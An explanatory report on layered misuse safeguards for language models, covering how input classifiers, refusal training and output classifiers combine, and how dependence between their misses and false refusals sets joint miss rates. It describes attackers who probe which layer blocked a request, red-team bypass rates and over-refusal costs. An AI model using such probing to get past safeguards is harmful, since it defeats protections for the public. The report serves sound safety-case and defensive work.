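# Choosing dependence assumptions for AI safeguards facing mixed adversarial and incidental threats

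## Layered safeguards, the people who send requests, and the question of dependence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do harm. Companies that offer these models to the public therefore add safeguards. One safeguard might check incoming requests, another might check answers before they go out, and the model itself is trained to decline certain tasks. Each sometimes fails, so developers use several together, a strategy engineers call defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies the strategy to a model's whole life, from research to public release.

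*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) depicts layered safeguards as a row of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, but a harmful request that slips through one slice will probably hit the next, so "if one safeguard fails the others may still succeed". If the holes are in the same places in every slice, a second slice adds nothing. How far they line up depends on the safeguards, and it may also depend on who sends the requests, since someone who finds a hole by accident may not find the same one as someone who spends a week looking.

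### One request and three layers

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, maps five practices developers currently use to make misuse harder, from filtering dangerous material out of the training data to controlling who gets access to a model. Only some safeguards stand directly between a request and a harmful answer. Each of those is a layer, and together they make up the stack.

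In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe the kind of safeguard stack they expect leading AI companies to use. Suppose someone asks a chatbot with such a stack to write an email that appears to come from a bank and tricks the reader into giving up a password.

The request first goes through an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that only scores text for harmfulness. If the score is above a threshold, the service rejects the request at once and logs the incident. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one system, tested at the AI developer Anthropic, in which a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 was the input classifier for the larger Claude Sonnet 3.7.

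If the score stays below the threshold, the request reaches the main model, whose refusal training is the second layer. The developer has trained the model on written principles that rule out certain kinds of help, so the model may recognise the fake bank email as fraud and decline to write it.

If the model writes the email anyway, an output classifier scores the answer before the user has all of it. Anthropic's earlier output classifier scored the answer alone, while the one in Clymer and colleagues' design scores the request and the answer together. Including the request could matter for the fake bank email, because "Your account is locked, please confirm your details" reads like an ordinary bank notice until one knows what the user asked for. Cunningham and colleagues found this weakness in Anthropic's earlier classifier and moved to an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer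 in light of the request.

The email reaches the user only if all three layers let it through. One layer is enough to stop it.

That last point does not hold for every pair of classifiers. To save compute, Cunningham and colleagues also built a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part, about 10%, to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The service blocks an exchange only if the second classifier flags it too. The second classifier never scores the exchanges that the first one lets through. A cascade like this counts as one layer, even though it contains two models.

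Clymer and colleagues list further safeguards that work on the sender over time: identity checks, account bans for people who keep making suspicious requests, cash rewards for anyone who reports a jailbreak (a way of getting around the safeguards), and daily updates that block the reported jailbreaks. These measures matter more for repeat users than for a new user making a single request, which they do little about.

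### Misses and false refusals

A layer misses when it lets through a request or an answer it should have stopped. Its individual miss rate is the share of harmful requests it misses, and the joint miss rate is the share that every layer in the stack misses.

Neither rate means much unless we know whose requests it includes. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts can bypass safeguards about half the time. That figure should not be applied to people who ask only once.

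A layer's individual miss rate is the share of all harmful requests it would miss if it worked alone, including requests that an earlier layer would have stopped. Measuring this rate for an output classifier requires harmful answers, which a well-trained model refuses to produce. Testers can get them from a version of the model that answers every request, which Clymer and colleagues call the "pre-mitigation" assistant. In live use, an output classifier receives only what has got past the input classifier and the model's own refusal, and its miss rate there can be much higher or lower than its individual miss rate.

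The opposite error is a false refusal, in which the service blocks or refuses a harmless request. For example, it might refuse a nurse who asks about lethal doses in order to avoid them. Developers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Lowering a classifier's threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

Even a low refusal rate can affect many people. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic (the requests of actual users), and that this limited its use in practice. Their new system flagged 0.05%. On a million requests, those rates come to 3,800 and 500. Some of those refusals will have been correct, but ordinary traffic is mostly harmless, so a fair share were presumably errors. Another layer can add false refusals and computing costs, so it is justified only if it catches harmful requests that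 the other layers miss.

### Who sends the requests

A population here is a group of people who put a similar kind of pressure on the safeguards. Three populations are enough for most purposes.

An incidental user sends a request that would lead to harm, without intending to cause harm or evade safeguards. For example, someone who wants a stronger home-made bathroom cleaner might ask the chatbot what to mix, and the wrong recipe would fill the room with toxic gas. This person may not know that the chatbot has safeguards. If refused, they will probably accept the refusal or explain in good faith what the cleaner is for.

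A casual misuser wants an answer that the rules forbid and rephrases or retries to get it, but does not study the safeguards. An example is a student who wants a forged doctor's note to get out of an exam. The student knows that chatbots refuse some requests and may have learned a few tricks from friends. When the first attempt fails, the student claims the note is for a school play. After a few more attempts, the student gives up or finds a template elsewhere.

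A determined attacker adapts requests to the safeguards in place. For example, a fraud gang that needs thousands of fake bank emails keeps notes on which requests the service blocks at once, which ones the model declines in its own words, and which answers break off halfway. These differences hint at which layer stopped each request, and the gang uses that information to write the next one.

People who test AI systems have made similar distinctions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, plays both hostile attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents 24,000 test prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, written for two kinds of user. "Naive" users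 ask for hazardous material directly, while "knowledgeable" users wrap the request in a misleading context, for instance by claiming to be safety researchers. AILuminate leaves out a further type, the expert who works in a feedback loop with the system, who is very nearly the determined attacker defined above. Its categories fit innocent users less well. Even its naive users are malicious or vulnerable people, so it excludes the bathroom cleaner, and because each test consists of one prompt and one response, it also excludes anyone who retries.

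Industrial security also sorts threats by sender. The standard IEC 62443, which covers the control systems of factories and power plants, has four security levels, and Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* matches each to a type of sender. The lowest level protects against "casual or coincidental violations" by people with no attack skills who make mistakes, and the highest protects against nation states with large teams and long campaigns.

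The boundaries between the three populations are blurred. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an earlier version of the MLCommons test, which used a typical user, a malicious user and a user at risk of self-harm. The paper acknowledges that these concepts are contested and that a user's intent cannot always be inferred from the prompt. For example, a company that trains its staff to spot fraud might ask for exactly the same fake bank email as the gang.

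Skill and persistence do not always go together either. Clymer and colleagues build their analysis around "novices", who have little or no experience in the dangerous field and less than $30,000 to spend, but who put more than two weeks into an attempt to cause large-scale harm.

People also move between the three populations. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, users escalate or stop. An incidental user who escalates starts to look like a casual misuser. The populations are therefore best treated as rough types for estimating risk, since a developer often can't tell which one an account belongs to.

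### Two layers that each miss 10%

Suppose a developer tests an input classifier on 1,000 harmful requests and, separately, an output classifier on the answers to those requests. Each classifier misses 100, so each has an individual miss rate of 10%. What is the joint miss rate?

Together, the two classifiers could miss 1% of requests or 10%, depending on how often their misses coincide. Under independence, misses coincide only by chance. The output classifier then misses a tenth of the 100 requests that got past the input classifier, just as it misses a tenth of all the others, so 10 requests get past both. Under worst-case dependence, misses coincide as much as the individual miss rates allow, so all 100 requests get past both classifiers and the stack is only as good as its best layer. This might happen if both classifiers learned from similar examples and the 100 requests are written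 in a style absent from those examples.

| Out of 1,000 harmful requests | Both layers miss | Only the input classifier misses | Only the output classifier misses | Neither misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses coincide only by chance | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| Misses coincide as much as possible | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Each classifier misses exactly 100 requests in both rows. Someone who has only the two individual rates cannot tell which row describes the actual stack, and testing each classifier alone on more requests would not help. The true joint rate may also lie between the two rows. To get a joint rate from the individual rates, an analyst has to add a dependence assumption, which is an assumption about how often different layers miss the same requests.

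### What the assumption does in a safety case

The choice matters in practice because developers increasingly have to argue that their safeguards are good enough. Other dangerous industries make such arguments in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out how an AI developer might handle misuse, follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, but once the model has that ability, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

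Some models have now reached that stage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, but complete safety cases are still rare. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an aspiration and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

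In Clymer and colleagues' example, the safety case's main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not push expected harm above a set threshold. In a much simplified version with invented numbers, a developer expects 50,000 harmful requests a year and has reason to think that up to 1,000 harmful answers would be tolerable. One layer with a 10% miss rate lets 5,000 through, so the developer adds a second layer with the same miss rate. With the tests and safeguards fixed, the dependence assumption alone decides whether the safety case succeeds. Under independence, the number falls to 500 and the safety case succeeds. Under worst-case dependence, the second layer catches nothing the first one missed, so the number stays at 5,000 and the safety case fails.

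A developer can avoid part of this problem by testing the layers together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that its members test safeguards individually and in combination, because a combined test can reveal weaknesses in parts that work well in isolation. Similarly, in Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer's red team attacks the classifiers and the refusal training together, so any request that gets past all of them appears directly in the results. The developer tests account bans separately, then adds the extra time an attacker would need because of them.

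The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the same work, notes that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical. It recommends testing the components separately and then fusing the results, which requires an assumption about how the components fail together. Even when a combined test is practical, it measures the joint miss rate only for the kind of attacker the red team represents. Clymer and colleagues' red team stands in for novices intent on serious harm, so its results don't show how often the same safeguards would fail the person with the bathroom cleaner.

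An analyst with a mix of senders and an incomplete set of tests has to choose between two policies. The first is to assume worst-case dependence for everyone, which means treating the stack as no better than its best layer. The second is to make separate dependence assumptions for incidental users, casual misusers and determined attackers, calculate a joint miss rate for each group, and add up the risk across groups.

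## What each dependence assumption says about joint misses

Independence and worst-case dependence each give one value in the range of possible joint miss rates. The individual miss rates determine the minimum and maximum of that range, and simple counting is enough to find them.

Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach two layers, which miss shares p₁ and p₂ of them. Any request that both layers miss is among those the better layer misses, so the joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two rates. There is sometimes a lower limit above zero too. If one layer misses 600 requests and the other misses 700, that makes 1,300 misses on only 1,000 requests, so at least 300 requests must get past both. When the two rates add up to 100% or less, the misses can fit side by side and the lower limit is zero. In symbols:

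max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

Worst-case dependence gives the upper bound on the joint miss rate. The joint miss rate reaches this bound when the weaker layer misses everything the better layer misses. If an input classifier misses 10% of requests and an output classifier misses 40%, the worst case is a joint miss rate of 10%. The output classifier then misses every request the input classifier misses, plus another 30% of requests that the input classifier stops.

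Some assumptions are more optimistic than independence. Two layers that each miss 10% of requests could have a joint miss rate of zero, for example if one misses only requests in Welsh and the other only requests in English. The lower bound on the joint miss rate is above zero only when the layers perform so badly that their miss rates add up to more than 100%. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. On 558 risky snippets of code from another team's test set, a layer of fixed rules missed 431 and the best of three language-model judges missed 336, counting referrals to a human as misses, so both must have missed at least 209 of the same snippets.

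### More than two layers

With k layers, the upper bound is still the lowest individual miss rate. For the lower bound, it is easier to count catches. Each layer catches a share 1 − p of the requests, and together the layers can't catch more than the sum of those shares. Whatever is left over must get past all of them:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ)

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents built from several components, proves that both limits are attainable for any number of components, so no argument from the individual rates alone can narrow the range.

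For three layers that each miss 10%, independence gives a joint miss rate of 0.1% and worst-case dependence gives 10%, a hundredfold difference. The difference is tenfold with two such layers and a thousandfold with four, so the dependence assumption matters more as layers are added. Under worst-case dependence, a new layer lowers the joint miss rate only if it misses less than every existing layer. A developer who applied that assumption strictly would therefore have no reason to add layers and would put all the effort into improving the best one.

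Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, in which the analyst should use the whole range of possible joint failure rates unless a test has shown that the safeguards fail independently. For two safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time, the joint failure rate would be "somewhere between 0 and 10%". That range is safe but not very informative, and a developer who has tested both safeguards on the same requests can estimate the rate more precisely.

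### Measuring the overlap with φ

For two layers, one extra number is enough to locate the joint miss rate exactly. Score each layer 1 on every request it misses and 0 on every request it catches. Phi (φ) is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores. The covariance of the columns is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and each column has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging the definition of correlation gives:

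joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the rate under independence, and the rest is the correction for overlap.

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of requests, and a test finds that 3% get past both. The formula becomes 0.03 = 0.01 + φ × 0.09, so φ is about 0.22. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 get past the first layer, and the second layer catches 70 of those, compared with 90 under independence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that a positive correlation shrinks the benefit of a second layer without removing it.

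φ can be misleading when the layers have different miss rates, because it can then never reach 1. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, give the example of two events with probabilities of 30% and 20%. Their correlation can only lie between about −0.33 and 0.76, and an analyst who puts −1 into the formula gets a joint probability of −12.3%, which is nonsense. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the ceiling is:

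highest possible φ = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

This ceiling can be very low. If a careful classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and a crude keyword filter misses 50%, the highest possible φ is about 0.10. At that value, the filter misses every harmful request that the classifier misses and so adds nothing, but an analyst who saw a φ of 0.10 might think the two were nearly independent. Yang therefore also reports φ as a share of its ceiling, and for this pair that share is 1.

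The effect of a given φ also depends on the layers' miss rates. When both layers miss 10%, a φ of 0.22 triples the joint miss rate compared with independence. When both miss 1%, the same φ gives a joint miss rate of 0.23%, 23 times the 0.01% expected under independence. A developer who measures φ on very hard test prompts, where the layers miss a lot, can't simply apply it to ordinary requests, where they miss little.

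With three layers, knowing φ for every pair does not determine how often all three miss together. If each layer misses 10% and each pair jointly misses 3%, the share that gets past all three could be anything from 0 to 3%. That range is still much narrower than the 0 to 10% that the individual rates allow. Measuring more than pairs can narrow it further. In a problem where every component must succeed, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* could guarantee a success rate of only about 25% from pairwise measurements, but about 41% with additional measurements of how the components behaved together.

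### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A plant may have two backup pumps in case one fails, but a flood or a maintenance mistake can disable both at once. The beta factor (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from such a common cause.

Applied to safeguards, the method splits each layer's miss rate p into a part βp that strikes both layers together and a part (1 − β)p that strikes each layer separately. For two layers with the same miss rate, this gives approximately:

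joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each layer misses 10% of requests and both miss 3%, β is about 0.24. Of the 30 requests in 1,000 that get past both layers, about 24 do so through a common cause and about 6 by coincidence. Because β excludes the coincidences, it is a little lower than 30%, the share of each layer's misses that the other layer also misses.

If a common cause always defeats every layer, as the model assumes, a third layer with a 10% miss rate lowers the joint miss rate only from 3% to about 2.5%, and adding more layers can never bring it below 2.4%. This may be too pessimistic for some safeguards, since a cause that makes two classifiers fail might not affect a third. Risk assessments of US nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, the alpha factor and Multiple Greek Letter models, which distinguish failures of two components from failures of three or more.

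After two pumps fail, an engineer can inspect them and often find out whether the same flood damaged both. When two classifiers miss the same fake bank email, it is much harder to tell a common cause from a coincidence. A developer can calculate β from the joint miss rate, as above, but the "24 requests with a common cause" are inferred from the model rather than observed.

### Counting equivalent layers

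Yang proposes a measure that is easier to interpret: how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate? To answer this for layers with different miss rates, Yang takes their geometric mean g, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The number of "multiplication-equivalent layers" is then:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the pair with individual miss rates of 10% and a joint miss rate of 3%, this is ln(0.03) / ln(0.10), or about 1.5, so the two layers together protect about as well as one and a half independent layers, each with a 10% miss rate.

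The following table compares the three measures for two layers that each miss 10%.

| Joint miss rate | φ | Beta factor | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independence) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3% | 0.22 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| 10% (worst-case dependence) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

All the rows are realistic possibilities except perhaps the last: Yang's own pairs of safeguards had φ values from about zero to 0.6.

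The count of equivalent layers has the same weakness as φ when the individual miss rates differ. The careful classifier and the crude keyword filter have a geometric mean miss rate, g, of about 7.1%. If the filter adds nothing, the joint miss rate is 1%, yet the formula gives 1.74 layers. The lowest possible count for a stack is ln(lowest individual miss rate) / ln(g), which equals 1 only if all layers have the same miss rate, so a count is hard to interpret without its minimum. Yang had this problem with a real blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of harmful actions. When the blocklist was paired with a language-model judge, the count could not have been below 1.83, even with complete overlap.

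A stack with a high layer count can still let through many harmful requests. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful requests count as two full layers, but together they let through a quarter of those requests.

### Why the worst case reverses for false refusals

A harmful request succeeds only if every layer misses it, but a single refusal is enough to stop a harmless one. Suppose three layers each wrongly refuse 2% of the questions that nurses ask about drug doses. If they all refuse the same questions, the nurses lose 2% of their answers. If each refuses different ones, they lose 6%. In general:

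largest single false refusal rate ≤ total false refusal rate ≤ sum of the individual rates (or 100%, if the sum is higher)

Overlap is now the best case, because the nurse loses only one answer when two layers refuse the same question. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calls this reversal "dependence duality". Its example is an AI agent that works through a task in several steps, where one wrong step ruins the task. Positive dependence between errors helps such an agent because the errors concentrate in a few tasks and leave the others intact, but it harms a redundant system, which fails only when all its parts fail.

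For the nurses' questions, assuming independence gives a total false refusal rate of 5.9%, almost the same as the worst case of 6%. So when false refusals are rare, independence is close to the most pessimistic assumption, whereas for misses it can be far too optimistic.

The upper bound for false refusals is useful only when each layer's rate is low. If four layers each refuse 0.05% of harmless traffic, the rate at which Anthropic's newer classifier system flagged requests, together they refuse at most 0.2%. If each refuses 25%, together they could refuse all of it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* applies the same arithmetic to four components that each succeed 75% of the time, and describes as "right and useless" the result that their guaranteed rate of joint success is zero.

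A developer can't infer the overlap in two classifiers' false refusals from the overlap in their misses, or the reverse, because misses happen on harmful requests and false refusals on harmless ones. Two classifiers might both miss fraud written in an unusual style but wrongly refuse harmless requests on different topics. A developer who wants to be cautious about both errors should therefore assume complete overlap for misses and, without contradiction, as little overlap as possible for false refusals.

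### When the bounds apply

All of these formulas hold only if the individual miss rates come from the same population and the same inputs, and the layers do not alter each other's behaviour.

To see why the population matters, suppose incidental users send 600 of 900 harmful requests, and both layers catch all 600. Casual misusers send the other 300, and each layer misses 30% of those, independently of the other. Each layer then misses 90 requests, and 27 get past both. Across all 900 requests, the individual miss rate is 10% and the joint miss rate is 3%, as in the case with a φ of 0.22. The correlation comes entirely from mixing the two groups, because the layers miss independently within each group.

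Assuming worst-case dependence does not protect an analyst who uses individual miss rates from the wrong population. With the same numbers, an analyst who has only the pooled rates would put the worst case at 10%, but for the casual misusers the worst case is 30% and the actual joint miss rate is 9%.

It is hard to keep the inputs the same when attackers adapt. Suppose testers write one version of the fake bank email that gets past the input classifier and a different version that gets past the output classifier. Their records will show that both layers missed "the fake bank email", although no single version got past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse in such records: whether attackers can defeat each safeguard for the same harmful task, whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, and how often an attacker defeats the assembled stack. The formula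 with φ applies only to the second question, and answering one question does not determine the answers to the others.

The upper bound can fail if attackers write new prompts for the complete stack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards as assembled pipelines, the attack success rates were 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points higher than against the stronger safeguard alone. This would be impossible if the prompts were the same in both tests and the layers didn't affect each other. Differences this small may well be noise, but the bounds would not rule out larger ones, because the attackers searched for different prompts each time.

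In live measurements, later layers receive only what earlier ones let through. If the input classifier misses 10% of requests and the output classifier misses 30% of the harmful answers that reach it, with no other layer in between, the joint miss rate is exactly 3%. Multiplying the rates here doesn't require independence, because the 30% already includes the effect of the overlap. The Fréchet bounds require the output classifier's individual miss rate, so using the 30% in them would be a mistake.

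Finally, some safeguards change what the others receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested one that adds instructions pushing the model towards refusing, and another that replaces the request with several altered copies and takes a majority vote over the results. They ran seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts, first separately and then as a stack. The separate safeguards refused 60 different prompts between them, but the stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. No dependence assumption could have predicted those 23, because the safeguards behaved differently when combined.

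Classifiers that only read text and return a score come closer to meeting the condition. But a developer who loosens one classifier's threshold after adding another changes the first classifier's individual miss rate and needs to measure it again.

### Carrying an unknown dependence through a calculation

A safety case has to combine the joint miss rate with the number of requests and the resulting harm, all of which are uncertain. Analysts can use probability bounds analysis to combine them without guessing at unknown dependences. They enter ranges instead of single numbers and get a range for the result. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) surveys ways to include whatever the analyst knows about dependence, even if that is nothing.

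Suppose tests of two layers show that one has a miss rate between 8% and 12%, the other has a miss rate between 5% and 10%, and φ is between 0 and 0.4. Within these ranges the joint miss rate rises with each input, so the analyst needs only two calculations, one with all the low values and one with all the high ones. This procedure, which Miralles-Dolz and colleagues use for uncertain events, gives a joint rate between 0.4% and 5.1%. For the developer who expects 50,000 harmful requests a year, that means between 200 and about 2,550 harmful answers. With no information about φ, the range would be 0 to 5,000.

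If 1,000 harmful answers are tolerable, neither range settles the safety case. The developer can also calculate how low φ would have to be to stay within that limit. With both miss rates at their highest values, the evidence against overlap would have to show that φ is no higher than about 0.08.

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of dependence that are easy to confuse. One is the correlation between the events themselves, in this case the misses. The other concerns the analyst's uncertainty about the rates. Suppose a developer thinks each of two layers misses either 5% or 15% of requests, with equal probability, and that the misses are independent. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, there is a one in four chance that both rates are 15%. If both estimates come from the same test set, which may have been too easy, that chance could be one in two. If both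 rates are 15%, the joint miss rate is 2.25%, more than twice the 1% the developer would get by using the average rate of 10% for both layers.

Larger models need a computer search. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, divides the range of each uncertain input into slices and combines the slices into cells. The computer finds the highest and lowest possible results within each cell. It then works out how to distribute probability across the cells to make the overall result as high or as low as possible, without changing what the analyst knows about each input separately. Iskandar demonstrates this on a decision about how many imported animals to test for a disease, with four uncertain inputs and 160,000 cells. Simpler treatments of dependence produced narrower ranges, which would have implied more certainty than the evidence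 supported.

A search for the worst-case dependence is necessary in a larger model because complete overlap is not always the worst case there. Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs*, looked for the most dangerous dependence in engineering models. They often found it at the Fréchet bounds, as expected when the result only rises or only falls as each input increases, but in other models the worst case was a less obvious pattern. For joint misses alone, more overlap is always worse, so an analyst needs the search only after adding other uncertain quantities, such as the number of requests each population sends or the harm that one answer can do.

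## Why safeguards miss the same requests when nobody is trying to defeat them

Several safeguards can miss the same request even when nobody is trying to defeat them. Someone who wants a stronger bathroom cleaner, for example, doesn't know which safeguards will check the request and isn't aiming for a gap they share. The safeguards' failures can still be correlated, so multiplying their miss rates can understate the chance that all of them miss the request.

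Software engineers made the same mistake in the 1970s and 1980s. To make critical software safer, they had several teams write the same program separately and ran the programs side by side. They expected the programs to fail on different inputs if the teams never spoke to each other. Later research explains why this is wrong, and most of the explanation also applies to safeguards.

### Some requests are hard for every layer

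In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined all the programs that different teams might write for one task. On any given input, some share of those programs would fail. For safeguards, the equivalent share is a request's difficulty, θ, which is the probability that a typical safeguard misses the request.

Take one request and two layers built independently. Each layer misses the request with probability θ, and neither affects the other, so both miss it with probability θ². Over all requests, the individual miss rate is the average of θ, written E[θ], and the joint miss rate is the average of θ². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

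joint miss rate = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the joint miss rate under independence. A variance can't be negative, so assuming independence underestimates the joint miss rate by exactly the variance in difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee proved that independence holds only if θ is the same for practically every input.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmful requests are hard, with a difficulty of 0.5, and the other 900 are easy, with a difficulty of 0.01.

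| | Requests | First layer misses | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard requests (θ = 0.5) | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Easy requests (θ = 0.01) | 900 | 9 | 0.1 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 59 | about 25 |

Each layer misses 59 of 1,000 requests, or 5.9%. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected 3.5 joint misses, but there are about 25, roughly seven times as many, and the correlation between the layers' misses (φ) is 0.39. The misses overlap because 50 of the 59 requests that get past the first layer are hard ones, and the second layer misses half of those too. This happens even though the layers have no common flaw and never influence each other.

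A third layer of the same kind would leave 12.5 requests, compared with 0.2 if the layers failed independently. By then almost all the remaining requests are hard, so each new layer only halves their number.

The correlation between two layers' misses depends on the mix of requests as much as on the layers. High difficulty alone does not produce a correlation. If every request had a difficulty of 0.5, each layer would miss half of them and a quarter would get past both, as independence predicts. A developer who tested the layers on only the 100 hard requests would therefore find a φ of zero, although φ is 0.39 on the full set.

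The overlap in failures is largest, relative to chance, when most inputs are trivially easy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which no program ever fails on 99% of inputs. A single program fails 0.58% of the time and two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Adding the second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures.

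The model describes averages over all the programs that teams might have written. A particular pair may do much better or worse than average, and Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs can fail on entirely separate inputs. A developer can't easily measure θ, because that would take many independently built safeguards, all tested on the same request. Developers therefore have reason to expect some overlap, but they still have to measure how much there is between their own safeguards.

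### Layers that find different requests hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that an input is equally hard for every team. That may be reasonable for two similar language models, but it is less so for a language model and a list of forbidden phrases. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model by giving each way of building a program its own difficulty. With θ_A for one method and θ_B for the other, the formula becomes:

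joint miss rate = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same requests tend to be hard for both methods. If the difficulties are unrelated, it is zero, and the stack's miss rate is the product of the two methods' miss rates. If requests that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the stack misses fewer requests than independence predicts.

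For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 people describe a dangerous mixture in words that are not on the list of forbidden phrases. The list misses half of these requests, while the language model misses 1%. Another 100 people mention the mixture in one line of a very long message about housework. The language model misses half of these, and the list misses 1%. Each layer misses 1% of the remaining 800. Each layer still misses 5.9% of all requests, but only about one request gets past both, compared with 3.5 if their misses were independent and 25 if the same 100 requests were hard for both.

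Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two sets of real programs. It was positive in one and negative in the other, but the negative result came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They claim only that two programs built by different methods should do better on average than two built by the same method, if the individual failure rates are the same.

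That proviso matters because a different kind of layer can help less than a second layer of the same kind. In the first example, a second layer of the same kind cut the misses from 59 to 25. A different kind of layer that missed 60% of all requests, independently of the first, would leave 35.

For a larger stack, Littlewood and Miller found that spreading the layers evenly over the available methods is best, other things being equal. With five layers and three methods, this means using two methods twice and the third once.

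### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The positive covariance came from an experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). By then, engineers already relied on separately written programs, for instance to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

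Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and eight programs failed at once on two of those.

The students had made the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest, as the difficulty model would suggest.

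Pairs of programs varied widely in how much their failures overlapped. One Virginia program failed on 1,149 tests and one Californian program on 9,656. They failed together on 15, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent. Another Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and a second Californian program failed on all of them, though independence predicts less than one joint failure for that pair. An analyst who knew only that different people had written the programs could not have told which pair's failures were close to independent.

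The extra programs were still useful. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs using majority voting were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications. Safeguards differ from the programs they tested in at least one important way. A radar program has an exactly correct output, whereas the line between a harmful and a harmless request is often unclear.

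### Rules and AI judges that check an agent's actions

AI agents can run commands on a computer, and one bad command can delete a company's database. Yang tested the assumption on working safeguards for these agents.

Yang collected 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. Nobody adapted the actions to the safeguards during the study. The rule layer compared each action with 174 text patterns. The other four layers were AI judges, which are language models that read each action. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three were Anthropic's Claude models. A layer could allow the action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

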